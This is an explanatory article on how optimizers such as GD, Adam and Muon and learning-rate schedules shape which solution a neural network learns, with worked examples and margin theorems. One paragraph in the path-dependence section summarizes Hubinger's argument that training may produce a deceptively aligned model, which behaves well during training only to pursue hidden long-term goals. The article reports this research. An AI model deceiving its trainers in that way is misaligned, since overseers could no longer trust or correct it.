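# How the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule affect which solution a neural network learns

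## Why fitting the data does not settle which network is learned

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, with the weights through multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions, and returns an output, such as a label or a forecast. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. It uses a training set, which is a collection of examples with known answers, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's outputs on those examples get further from the answers. An algorithm called the optimizer lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps. The network at the end of a training run is that run's solution.

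Many networks have more weights than training examples. Such a network can usually interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example and its training loss is at or near zero. Many different weight settings can achieve this. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each training example gives one equation for the weights. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, there are 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns, and if one choice of weights satisfies them all, infinitely many do, as Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues point out in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). In a deep network the equations are nonlinear, but there are still more unknowns than equations. Large language models stop well short of zero loss on most of their training text, but many weight settings still share any given value of the loss.

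When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the training loss does not determine which one the network learns. The outcome may depend on the architecture (the form of the formula), the starting weights, and the training procedure. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty in the loss. Researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is and how much of it comes from the optimizer and its settings.

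### The update rules

In the formulas below, w stands for the weights, g for the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side".

Gradient descent (GD) computes g on the whole training set and moves all weights against it:

```
w ← w − η g
```

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same rule to a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and makes g noisy. Practitioners usually add momentum, a running sum m of past gradients in which a factor β, often 0.9, fades out the old ones:

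```
m ← β m + g
w ← w − η m
```

If the gradient g stays constant, m builds up to g / (1 − β), which is ten times g for β = 0.9. So momentum speeds up movement in directions where successive gradients agree.

Adam is the method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for every single weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v):

```
m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
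v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)      v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

Here t is the step number. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the third line corrects for this. The suggested settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. In the last line, Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Multiplying all gradients by 100 leaves the step unchanged because the factor cancels. A weight with tiny but steady gradients moves about as fast as a weight with huge ones, roughly η per step. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less, because m̂ averages out toward zero while v̂ does not. The constant ε limits how much Adam magnifies small gradients. For example, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ is a hundred times smaller than the default ε, so the weight moves by only about 1% of η per step.

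AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step:

```
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − κ w
```

where κ is the fraction of each weight that the step removes. An older recipe added a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. For SGD that comes to the same thing. For Adam it does not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed: the penalty's gradient also passes through the division, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW keeps the decay outside the division and shrinks every weight at the same rate.

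Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a hidden layer as a matrix W, with gradient matrix G and momentum matrix M:

```
M ← μ M + G
O ≈ U Vᵀ,   where M = U Σ Vᵀ
W ← W − η O
```

The factor μ plays the role of β. The second line uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into input directions (the columns of V), matching output directions (the columns of U), and the strength of the link between each pair (the singular values, in Σ). Muon keeps the directions and discards the strengths. If M has singular values 10 and 0.1, both become 1, so the weak direction grows 100-fold relative to the strong one. In practice, nobody computes the decomposition. Instead, as *NorMuon* (2025) describes, about five rounds of a polynomial iteration that takes little compute push the singular values toward one. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation restricts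 the method to the matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard method such as AdamW for everything else.

The same learning rate produces steps of different sizes under these rules. In a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, a typical entry of Muon's O is about 0.03, while *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the typical size for AdamW at 0.2 to 0.4. Software therefore often rescales Muon's step to match AdamW's. Comparing optimizers at one shared learning rate can easily mean comparing a fast run with a slow one.

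The learning rate also usually changes during training, following a rule called a schedule. Warm-up raises it from a small value over the first steps, some runs then hold it constant, and decay lowers it toward the end, either in sudden drops or along a smooth curve such as half a cosine wave. In example code from PyTorch's documentation, the learning rate rises linearly from 0.00003 to 0.0003 over 20 steps, then follows a cosine curve back down to 0.00003 over the next 80.

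### Two weights, one example

The smallest case with many solutions has two weights and one training example. Let the input be (1, 2) and the answer 5, so the model fits the example when w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5. Let the loss be half the squared error, which is zero at every point on that line. Training starts from w = (0, 0).

The gradient is the error times the input, (w₁ + 2·w₂ − 5) · (1, 2). It is always a multiple of (1, 2), so GD can only move along that direction. With η = 0.1, the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and GD converges to (1, 2).

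Adam without epsilon starts with the same gradient, (−5, −10). It divides −5 by 5 and −10 by 10, so both weights move by η. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, and the division cancels that factor of two at every step, so the two weights stay equal. Adam stops at (5/3, 5/3), the only point on the line with equal weights.

The solutions found by GD and Adam both have zero loss, but on the input (1, 0) GD's gives 1 and Adam's gives about 1.67. They agree only on multiples of the training input (1, 2).

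Muon finds the same solution as GD in this case. The two weights form a matrix with a single row, so the update has only one singular value. Setting that value to 1 changes the length of the step but not its direction.

The example follows a general pattern, at least for linear models. Wilson and colleagues observe that every gradient in a linear regression is a combination of the training inputs. Any method that starts at zero and only adds up gradients, with or without random batches and momentum, can therefore reach only one interpolating solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example that sum is 5 for GD's answer and about 5.6 for Adam's, but Adam's largest weight is smaller, 1.67 against 2. Wilson and colleagues prove that if some solution has weights of equal size, each with the same sign as its first update, then Adam and two related methods converge to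 that solution. With one training example this condition always holds. With many it often fails, and a general formula for Adam's answer is hard to find.

In this example, Adam's division determines which solution the run reaches, and the learning-rate decay determines whether it settles there. An ε much larger than the gradients would make the division nearly the same for both weights and bring Adam's answer back toward (1, 2). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) studies sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by exactly η at each step. With a constant η, sign descent ends up hopping back and forth across the line. If η shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the steps would still add up to an unlimited distance, the error goes to zero.

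Whether GD's or Adam's solution is better depends on the true rule behind the data, and one training example is not enough to determine which extra assumption fits that rule. If the rule is (2, 1.5), Adam's solution is closer. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem on which GD makes no errors on new data while Adam is wrong almost half the time. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which GD reached the smallest-norm solution, Adam reached a different one, and the adaptive methods were more accurate more often than not.

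The architecture also affects which solution is learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares a linear model with one in which each weight is the square of an adjustable number, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². Both models have the same loss as a function of w and use the same optimizer, but their weights follow different paths. In the second model, the gradient for each u has u as a factor, which speeds up a weight's growth as it gets larger. When both u's start at 0.01 and GD runs with very small steps on the example above, the second weight, whose input is twice as large, grows much faster than the first, and GD ends near (0.016, 2.49).

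| Training run | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, also Muon | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Adam without epsilon | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 |
| GD on squared weights | (0.016, 2.49) | 5 | 0.016 |

### Weights, function, implementation

Two solutions can differ in their weights, in the function they compute, or in their internal implementation of that function.

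A difference in weights is the easiest to find but the least informative. In a linear model it always changes the output on some input, as in the table, but in a deep network it may not change any output. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

Two solutions compute different functions if their outputs differ on at least one input. If that input resembles the training data, an ordinary test set can reveal the difference, but the input may also be of a kind that the training data never contained. For example, a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles may learn to classify by colour or by shape. Both rules give the same answers on red squares and blue circles, so it takes an input such as a blue square to show which one the classifier learned.

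Two solutions differ in implementation if they reach the same outputs by different internal steps. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) or as 2·max(0, x) − x. Only the first network has a unit that responds to negative numbers. This difference matters to anyone who wants to understand or edit a network by looking inside it.

Networks with nearly the same test error can compute different functions. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) trained four architectures to forecast the next day's price volatility of S&P 500 stocks, each with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for every combination. The errors on 564,795 held-out observations were nearly equal. It then trained the networks with each optimizer from identical starting weights, on identical batches in identical order.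 In eleven of twelve comparisons between optimizers, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs with either optimizer alone. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer. Predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The networks also relied on different parts of the past. In one recurrent architecture, the networks trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon relied more on the middle of the 100-day window.

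Volatility is very noisy, and a simple linear formula from econometrics had a lower error than any of the networks. When the signal is this weak, equally good predictors can disagree more than usual, so the size of the effect may not carry over to images or text. But neither tuning nor matching the starting point removed the difference.

### How much is up to the optimizer

The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for the optimizer's importance. It argues that researchers learned to compare optimizers by speed from convex optimization, where the loss has a single valley and every sound method reaches the same bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and methods that take different paths can end in different ones. The paper distinguishes the functions that an architecture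 can represent with some setting of its weights from the functions that training can reach. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation, but training may not reach some computations because the path to them crosses regions where the gradient vanishes. The paper concludes that the choice of optimizer should be treated more like the choice of architecture, and that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they want, even if training is somewhat slower.

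Pascanu and colleagues offer modest evidence, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method. One is a small experiment on forgetting, and the other reinterprets an existing technique for obtaining sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. The technique raises each adjustable number to a power before the network uses it, much like the squared weights above. Pascanu and colleagues note that one can instead leave the network unchanged and multiply each weight's step by a power of that weight's current size. Small weights then hardly move, and training relies on the few large ones.

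They raise an objection to this themselves, asking why the bias should go in the optimizer if a change of architecture can produce the same path. They do not dispute the equivalence, but reply that some biases are easier to express in the update rule, and that anyone who adapts an already trained model can change the optimizer but no longer the architecture. The two-weight example also shows the equivalence, since GD on the plain weights, with each step multiplied by the weight's size, follows the same path to (0.016, 2.49) from the same start. So for some effects there is no fact of the matter about whether the optimizer or the architecture caused them. The question is still meaningful when the architecture is fixed and only the optimizer changes, as in most experiments.

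A rival view is that the architecture and the data mostly determine which solution a network learns. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and Valle-Pérez (2020) estimated how often SGD and its variants learn a particular function that fits the training set, and how often random weights that fit the set would produce the same function. The two probabilities were close across a range of architectures and datasets. Mingard and Valle-Pérez conclude that networks generalize mainly because of how architectures map weights to functions, and that the optimizer and its settings cause second-order differences. The volume hypothesis is a related but stronger claim that solutions that generalize well fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so almost any search would find one. Differences that are second-order in explaining why networks generalize at all can still amount to several points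 of test accuracy, or to different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

Others hold that optimizers differ mainly in speed and in how much tuning they need. Loshchilov and Hutter partly support this view, since they traced a major part of Adam's poor performance against SGD on image tasks to how software implemented weight decay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, tested the idea by comparing runs at equal training loss instead of equal training time. In this comparison, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, but the effect of Adam's division remained. When they varied the strength of the division continuously, from none (plain momentum) to Adam's full square root, the differences in how updates spread across the weights persisted. In an image classifier, the strength of the division also changed which examples were hard for the network. Their measurements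 track the distribution of updates, so they do not rule out other lasting effects of the learning rate, such as on the curvature of the loss where training ends.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difference in training settings can easily look like a difference between optimizers. The paper reports training an image classifier from random starting weights at 25 different scales. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 hardly changed that. With Adam, AdamW and Muon at the same learning rate, test accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 points. However, 0.001 is Adam's default learning rate and is very small for SGD. A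 well-tuned SGD recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, reached 94.2% with no spread across starting scales. Das and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the starting weights depends on the whole training recipe, not on the optimizer alone.

### Path dependence

Das and colleagues measured one form of path dependence, which is how strongly a trained model's behaviour depends on details of the training process. The term covers whether runs with different random seeds agree, whether a small change of settings alters the result, and whether a model halfway through training resembles the final one. One of these properties need not imply the others. An optimizer can be highly reproducible from run to run and still consistently lead to a different function than another optimizer does. Low variation between seeds is therefore no evidence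 that the choice of optimizer does not affect which function is learned.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, care about path dependence because a model's behaviour during training may not reveal its goals. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers a model that performs well in training only as a means to some goal of its own. This model is assumed to act exactly like a well-meaning one throughout training, so the training loss cannot separate them and the outcome depends on the biases of the training process. Hubinger argues that if path dependence is high, training favours the model it can reach through a few changes that each improve performance a lot. A half-trained model already has rough goals of its own and, at some point, an understanding of its training. Extending those goals into the long term is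 then a small change that improves performance immediately, whereas matching them to the intended goals takes many small corrections. If path dependence is low, training finds roughly the simplest model that fits, and a deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, while an aligned one has to encode the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it. Deception takes extra computation, but Hubinger doubts that training penalizes this enough to prevent it. Hubinger therefore expects deception by default in both cases, and considers low path dependence slightly more likely, partly because of Mingard's results. Both arguments rest on assumptions about what is simple, or easy to reach, for gradient descent, which Hubinger does not test by experiment. If path dependence is high, inspecting and correcting a model early in training has a good chance of having a lasting effect, and changing the optimizer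 or schedule might alter which model emerges. If it is low, the model's early state matters much less.

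## Separable data: each optimizer maximizes a different margin

In the two-weight regression, GD and Adam each converged to weights that fit the data exactly. In classification on separable data, the usual loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. The optimizer determines the direction in which they grow, and for linear classifiers, theorems identify this direction.

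A linear classifier computes a score, w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and answers "plus" if the score is positive and "minus" if it is negative. Logistic regression learns w by minimizing the average, over all training examples, of

```
log(1 + e^(−m)),   where m = y (w · x)
```

The label y is +1 for a plus example and −1 for a minus example. The signed score m is positive when the classifier gets the example right, and the loss falls as m rises. The data are separable if some w gets every example right, which almost always holds when there are at least as many weights as examples. Doubling w doubles every score but changes no answer, so the direction of w determines the answers and its length affects only the classifier's confidence.

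### Why gradient descent finds the largest ℓ2 margin

On separable data, GD with a small enough learning rate makes the weights grow without bound, because it drives the gradient toward zero and the gradient is not zero at any finite w. If v is a weight vector that separates the data, moving w along v raises every signed score and so lowers every example's loss. The loss therefore slopes downward along v at every w, so the gradient there cannot be zero.

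As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine the updates. When an example's signed score m is large, the slope of its loss is about e^(−m) in size, so it pulls w in the direction of its signed input, z = y x, with about that strength. If two examples have signed scores of 1 and 2, the nearer one pulls e ≈ 2.7 times as hard. Once the weights are ten times longer, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples with the smallest signed score, called support vectors, still move the weights.

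The direction of w therefore tends to a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Let ŵ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … be such a sum, scaled so that every support vector has signed score 1 and every other example has more. Let v be any other weight vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. Then

```
v · ŵ = Σ aᵢ (v · zᵢ) ≥ Σ aᵢ = Σ aᵢ (ŵ · zᵢ) = ‖ŵ‖²
```

where ‖ŵ‖ is the ordinary length of ŵ. Since v · ŵ is at most ‖v‖ ‖ŵ‖, v is at least as long as ŵ. So ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a signed score of 1 or more. Put differently, among weights of a fixed length, this direction makes the smallest signed score as large as possible. That score is the ℓ2 margin, where ℓ2 is the name for ordinary length, and it equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

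Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this argument into a theorem. For every separable dataset, every starting point and every constant learning rate below a threshold that depends on the data,

```
w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)
```

where t is the number of steps, log is the natural logarithm and the remainder ρ grows far more slowly than log t. The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. The smallest signed score rises at a rate proportional to e^(−m), and the equation dm/dt = e^(−m) has the solution m = log t. The loss, about e^(−m), then falls like 1/t. Nothing in the loss mentions a margin, so the preference comes from GD itself.

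### A margin for every norm

A norm measures the size of a set of weights, and ordinary length is one example. Each norm has its own steepest step, the one that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size under that norm.

| Norm | Size of the weights | Steepest step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ordinary length | against the gradient | GD |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute weight | every weight moves by the same amount | sign descent |
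| ℓ1 | sum of absolute weights | only the weight with the largest gradient moves | coordinate descent |
| spectral | largest singular value of the weight matrix | all singular values of the step are equal | idealized Muon |

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that on separable data, steepest descent under a norm tends to the largest margin under the same norm. Their result covers two classes and the loss e^(−m). *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended it to many classes and to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. With many classes, the signed score is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes.

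The same argument works for every norm. Let γ be the largest possible margin under the norm, and let u be weights of size 1 that achieve it. A step of size η along u raises every signed score by at least ηγ, so it multiplies the loss by at most e^(−ηγ). The steepest step of the same size lowers the loss at least as much, apart from an error of order η². After steps of total length S, the loss is at most about e^(−γS), so the smallest signed score is at least about γS. The size of the weights is at most S plus their initial size. The margin is the smallest signed score divided by the size of the weights, so it is at least about γ for large S, and by definition it cannot exceed γ.

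This argument also explains the usual conditions on the learning rate. The errors of order η² must become negligible compared with S, which happens if the learning rate shrinks to zero. S must also grow without limit, so the sum of all learning rates must diverge. The schedule 0.1/√t meets both conditions, but 0.1/t² does not, because its learning rates sum to only about 0.16.

Adam approaches steepest descent as the learning rate shrinks, because the gradient then hardly changes over the steps that Adam's two running averages cover. So m̂ is close to the gradient g, √v̂ is close to |g|, and their ratio is close to +1 or −1 for every weight. This is sign descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm.

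Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam tends to the largest ℓ∞ margin. They assume that every step uses the whole training set, that epsilon is zero, that β₁ ≤ β₂ and that no entry of the first gradient is zero. The learning rate must never increase and must shrink to zero, and its sum over all steps must diverge. The proof also requires a technical condition, which holds for every schedule of the form t^(−a) with 0 < a ≤ 1.

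### The same data, two classifiers

Suppose the training data are the point (1, 2) with label +1 and the point (−1, −2) with label −1. Multiplying either input by its label gives (1, 2), so a classifier gets both points right or both wrong.

As in the two-weight regression, GD moves only along (1, 2) and tends to that direction, while sign descent and Adam move both weights equally and tend to (1, 1). Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the larger gradient and tends to (0, 1). Each direction has the largest margin under its own norm:

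| Direction | Method | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin | Score on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | GD | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | Adam | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | **2** | −2 |

All three classify the training data perfectly, but Adam's classifier labels the new point (3, −2) plus and the other two label it minus. So the solutions differ in the labels they predict as well as in their confidence.

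### What a million steps buys

These theorems describe the limit of infinite training, which GD approaches extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between the learned direction and its limit shrinks like 1/log t on almost every dataset, and that the gap between the current margin and the maximum margin shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring constants, both are about 0.14 after a thousand steps, 0.07 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10⁴³ steps.

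In the example above, suppose GD starts at (2, −1) instead of zero, with a learning rate of 0.1. This starting vector is perpendicular to (1, 2), and GD only adds multiples of (1, 2). The (2, −1) component of the weights therefore never changes, and it becomes small only relative to the growing component along (1, 2).

| GD steps | Training loss | Weights | Angle to (1, 2) | Score on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
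| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | (3.2, 1.5) | 39° | +6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | (4.6, 4.2) | 21° | +5.4 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | (7.4, 9.8) | 11° | +2.6 |

After a million steps, the weights are closer to Adam's direction than to GD's limit. The classifier switches to minus on (3, −2) only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, and on a real computer rounding errors can disrupt this slow growth much earlier. With starting weights ten times smaller, at (0.2, −0.1), the switch happens after a little over a hundred steps. So for any realistic run, the scale of the starting weights can matter more than the limit the theorem predicts. Here, making the constant learning rate ten times larger only cuts the number of steps GD needs to about a tenth.

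Soudry and colleagues infer from the slow rate that the margin can keep improving long after the classifier gets every training example right and the loss is tiny. This could explain why practitioners often gain from continued training at that stage, even when the loss on held-out data is rising. That loss can rise because larger weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes.

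Methods that divide out the size of the gradient can move the weights much faster, and the schedule has a large effect on these methods. In a million steps of sign descent from the same start, (2, −1), a learning rate of 0.1/√t moves each weight by about 200, and the result is within half a degree of the direction (1, 1). A learning rate of 0.1/t moves each weight by only 1.4, and the result, (3.4, 0.4), is still 38 degrees away. Both schedules meet the theorem's conditions and have the same limit, but only 0.1/√t gets close to it in a realistic time.

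Zhang and colleagues prove a similar dependence for Adam. When the learning rate decays like 1/t, their bound on the gap to the largest margin shrinks only like 1/log t. For slower decay the bound shrinks like a power of t, and the best rate, about t^(−1/3), comes from a learning rate proportional to t^(−2/3). These are worst-case bounds, but in their simulations the slowest decay they tried, t^(−0.3), closed the gap fastest.

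### Epsilon changes the limit

Epsilon also affects which margin Adam maximizes. Gradients shrink toward zero on separable data, so any positive epsilon eventually dominates Adam's denominator, and Adam then behaves like GD with momentum. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Adam maximizes the ℓ2 margin in this case. With the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, this change begins when signed scores reach about 18, since e^(−18.4) is about 10⁻⁸.

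Whether a run gets that far depends on the data and the learning rate. Fan and colleagues trained Adam on synthetic data with five classes and epsilons between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The weights first moved toward the largest ℓ∞ margin. After about 10,000 steps, as the gradients fell to the level of epsilon, the ℓ∞ margin began to shrink and the ℓ2 margin to grow. This happened earlier with larger epsilons. Zhang and colleagues ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random points in 50 dimensions and found hardly any difference between an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and none. In both cases Adam reached the largest ℓ∞ margin, while GD, with and without momentum, reached the largest ℓ2 margin. Of the ten datasets they generated, they used the one on which the two directions differed most, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it typically is.

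Both papers conclude that the theorem for the simplified algorithm, which omits epsilon, describes practice better than the theorem for the exact algorithm, because most runs end before epsilon matters. That is plausible for short runs, and it means that the limit of endless training is a poor guide here to what happens in an ordinary run.

### Small batches can remove Adam's preference

The theorem for Adam also assumes that every step uses the whole training set, which almost nobody does with large datasets. Nacson and colleagues showed in 2019 that SGD maximizes the ℓ2 margin with any batch size. But Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that batch size does make a difference for Adam.

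The reason lies in the order of two operations. With the whole training set, Adam first adds up the gradients of all the examples and then squares the sum, so the denominator matches the size of the numerator and only a sign remains. With one example at a time, Adam squares each example's gradient separately and averages the squares. The denominator is then roughly

```
√(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)   instead of   |g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N|
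```

for each weight, where gᵢ is the gradient from example i. The two can differ greatly when examples pull a weight in opposite directions.

Baek and colleagues built a dataset on which Adam's per-weight adjustment disappears when each step uses one example. The four examples are (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with positive labels. Within each example, all entries have the same absolute value, so the squared gradient is the same for all four weights. Adam's denominator is then also the same for all four, and dividing by it does not change the direction of the step. Adam reached the largest ℓ2 margin, like GD, when each step used one example, and the largest ℓ∞ margin when each step used all four. Baek and colleagues prove the single-example result for data of this kind if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays like t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

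The result also depends on the data. On four examples that each have one large entry in a different position, Adam with one example per step still reached the maximum ℓ∞-margin solution. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it reached a direction closer to the ℓ2 solution, though it maximized neither margin. Baek and colleagues could predict this direction from the data when β₂ was close to 1, but their prediction failed when β₂ was 0.1 or 0.5. On the same ten points, increasing the batch size to 2, 5 and then 10 moved the result progressively closer to the ℓ∞ solution. Batch size makes no difference on the dataset with (1, 2) and (−1, −2), because both points have the same signed input.

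Baek and colleagues prove that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, gets as close as desired to the largest ℓ∞ margin for any batch size if the momentum factor is close enough to 1. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, and with high enough momentum the average covers the whole dataset even when each batch holds a single example. Smaller batches need momentum closer to 1.

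They also suggest that this could explain why Adam's advantage over SGD tends to shrink with smaller batches, but that remains a conjecture because their analysis covers only linear classifiers. Even for linear classifiers, whether Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin depends on the batch size, β₂ and the data.

### Muon as theorists define it and as people run it

With a single output, Muon moves in the same direction as GD, as it did in the two-weight regression. With several classes, the weights form a matrix with one row per class, and the spectral norm differs from ordinary length. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that Muon tends to the largest spectral margin in this case, in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, a later version of the paper on steepest descent. Such a solution can use several directions at full strength without increasing the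 spectral norm, because that norm is just the largest singular value.

The theorem assumes that Muon makes all singular values of a step exactly equal. Actual software divides the gradient matrix by its ordinary length plus a small epsilon, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial to each singular value s:

```
s ← 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵
```

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version maximizes the ℓ2 margin in the limit, as GD does, if the learning rate is constant and small enough. (For matrices, the ℓ2 norm is called the Frobenius norm.) When the gradient is far smaller than epsilon, the division leaves singular values close to zero. For such values the s³ and s⁵ terms are negligible, and each round just multiplies s by 3.4445. Five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485, which preserves their ratios,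 so the step is proportional to the gradient.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The weights that maximize the ℓ2 margin have diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, while those that maximize the spectral margin have equal diagonal entries. In runs of 500,000 steps with five rounds of the polynomial, the ratio moved toward 2, sooner with larger epsilons.

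Setting epsilon to zero does not restore the spectral margin. Five rounds of the polynomial bring the singular values only roughly to 1, and in this example they leave the weaker direction with the larger weight, in a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4. The result is neither the ℓ2 nor the spectral solution. A different polynomial, 1.5 s − 0.5 s³, recovers the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the step count. By the formula in the theorem, step one million would need 69 rounds instead of five.

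The idealized versions of Muon and Adam each maximize their own margin, but when epsilon is positive, both tend toward maximizing GD's margin as training continues indefinitely. Wu and colleagues analyse full-batch linear classification and leave open whether anything similar happens late in the training of large networks.

### From linear classifiers to networks

The results carry over in a weaker form to homogeneous networks. In such a network, multiplying all weights by a factor c multiplies the output by c to the power L, where L is usually the number of layers. A ReLU network, which applies the function max(0, x) between layers of weights, is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (added constants). On separable data, its weights can also grow forever, and their direction again determines every predicted class.

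Lyu and Li showed in 2020 that GD on homogeneous networks tends toward directions that satisfy the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for maximizing the ℓ2 margin. For a linear classifier, only the direction with the largest margin satisfies them. For a network, other directions can satisfy them too, if small changes bring no first-order improvement in the margin, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that GD reaches the largest margin.

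Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding results for momentum methods, including Signum and Muon, and for Adam. For Muon, the network's size is measured by the largest spectral norm among its weight matrices. The theorems assume that each training step uses the whole dataset, that Adam's epsilon is zero, and that Muon is computed exactly. They also require the network's output to change smoothly with its weights, which rules out plain ReLU, and the direction of the weights to converge to one that classifies every example correctly.

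For a network with L layers, the learning rate has to shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum still diverges. With two layers, it must shrink faster than 1/√t. With four, it must shrink faster than t^(−3/4) but no faster than about 1/t, which is a narrow range. A constant rate doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a cosine schedule that ends at zero after a fixed number of steps.

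One of their results shows a lasting effect of the learning rate itself. Gronich and Vardi prove that the usual combination, with Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights, tends to a margin under a mixed norm:

```
size = max( (η_Adam / η_Muon) × largest spectral norm,  largest absolute value of the other weights )
```

Here η_Adam and η_Muon are the base learning rates of the two optimizers. Doubling Adam's rate while keeping Muon's fixed makes the spectral norms count twice as much, so the solution can rely more on the weights that Adam trains. The ratio of the two rates therefore affects which solution the run tends toward, as well as its speed.

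To test the theorems, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 2,048 examples. They trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8) and ten random seeds per method. GD with normalized steps ended with the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum and Adam with the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon with the largest spectral margin. Networks with plain ReLU, which the theorems do not cover, showed the same pattern. The direction of the weights hardly changed in the second half of training, so the runs came close to the convergence that the theorems assume. The experiment therefore confirms that the theory can describe networks of a few layers in finite time, but the runs used an epsilon of 10⁻²⁰ and a schedule chosen to satisfy the theorems, settings that few practitioners use.

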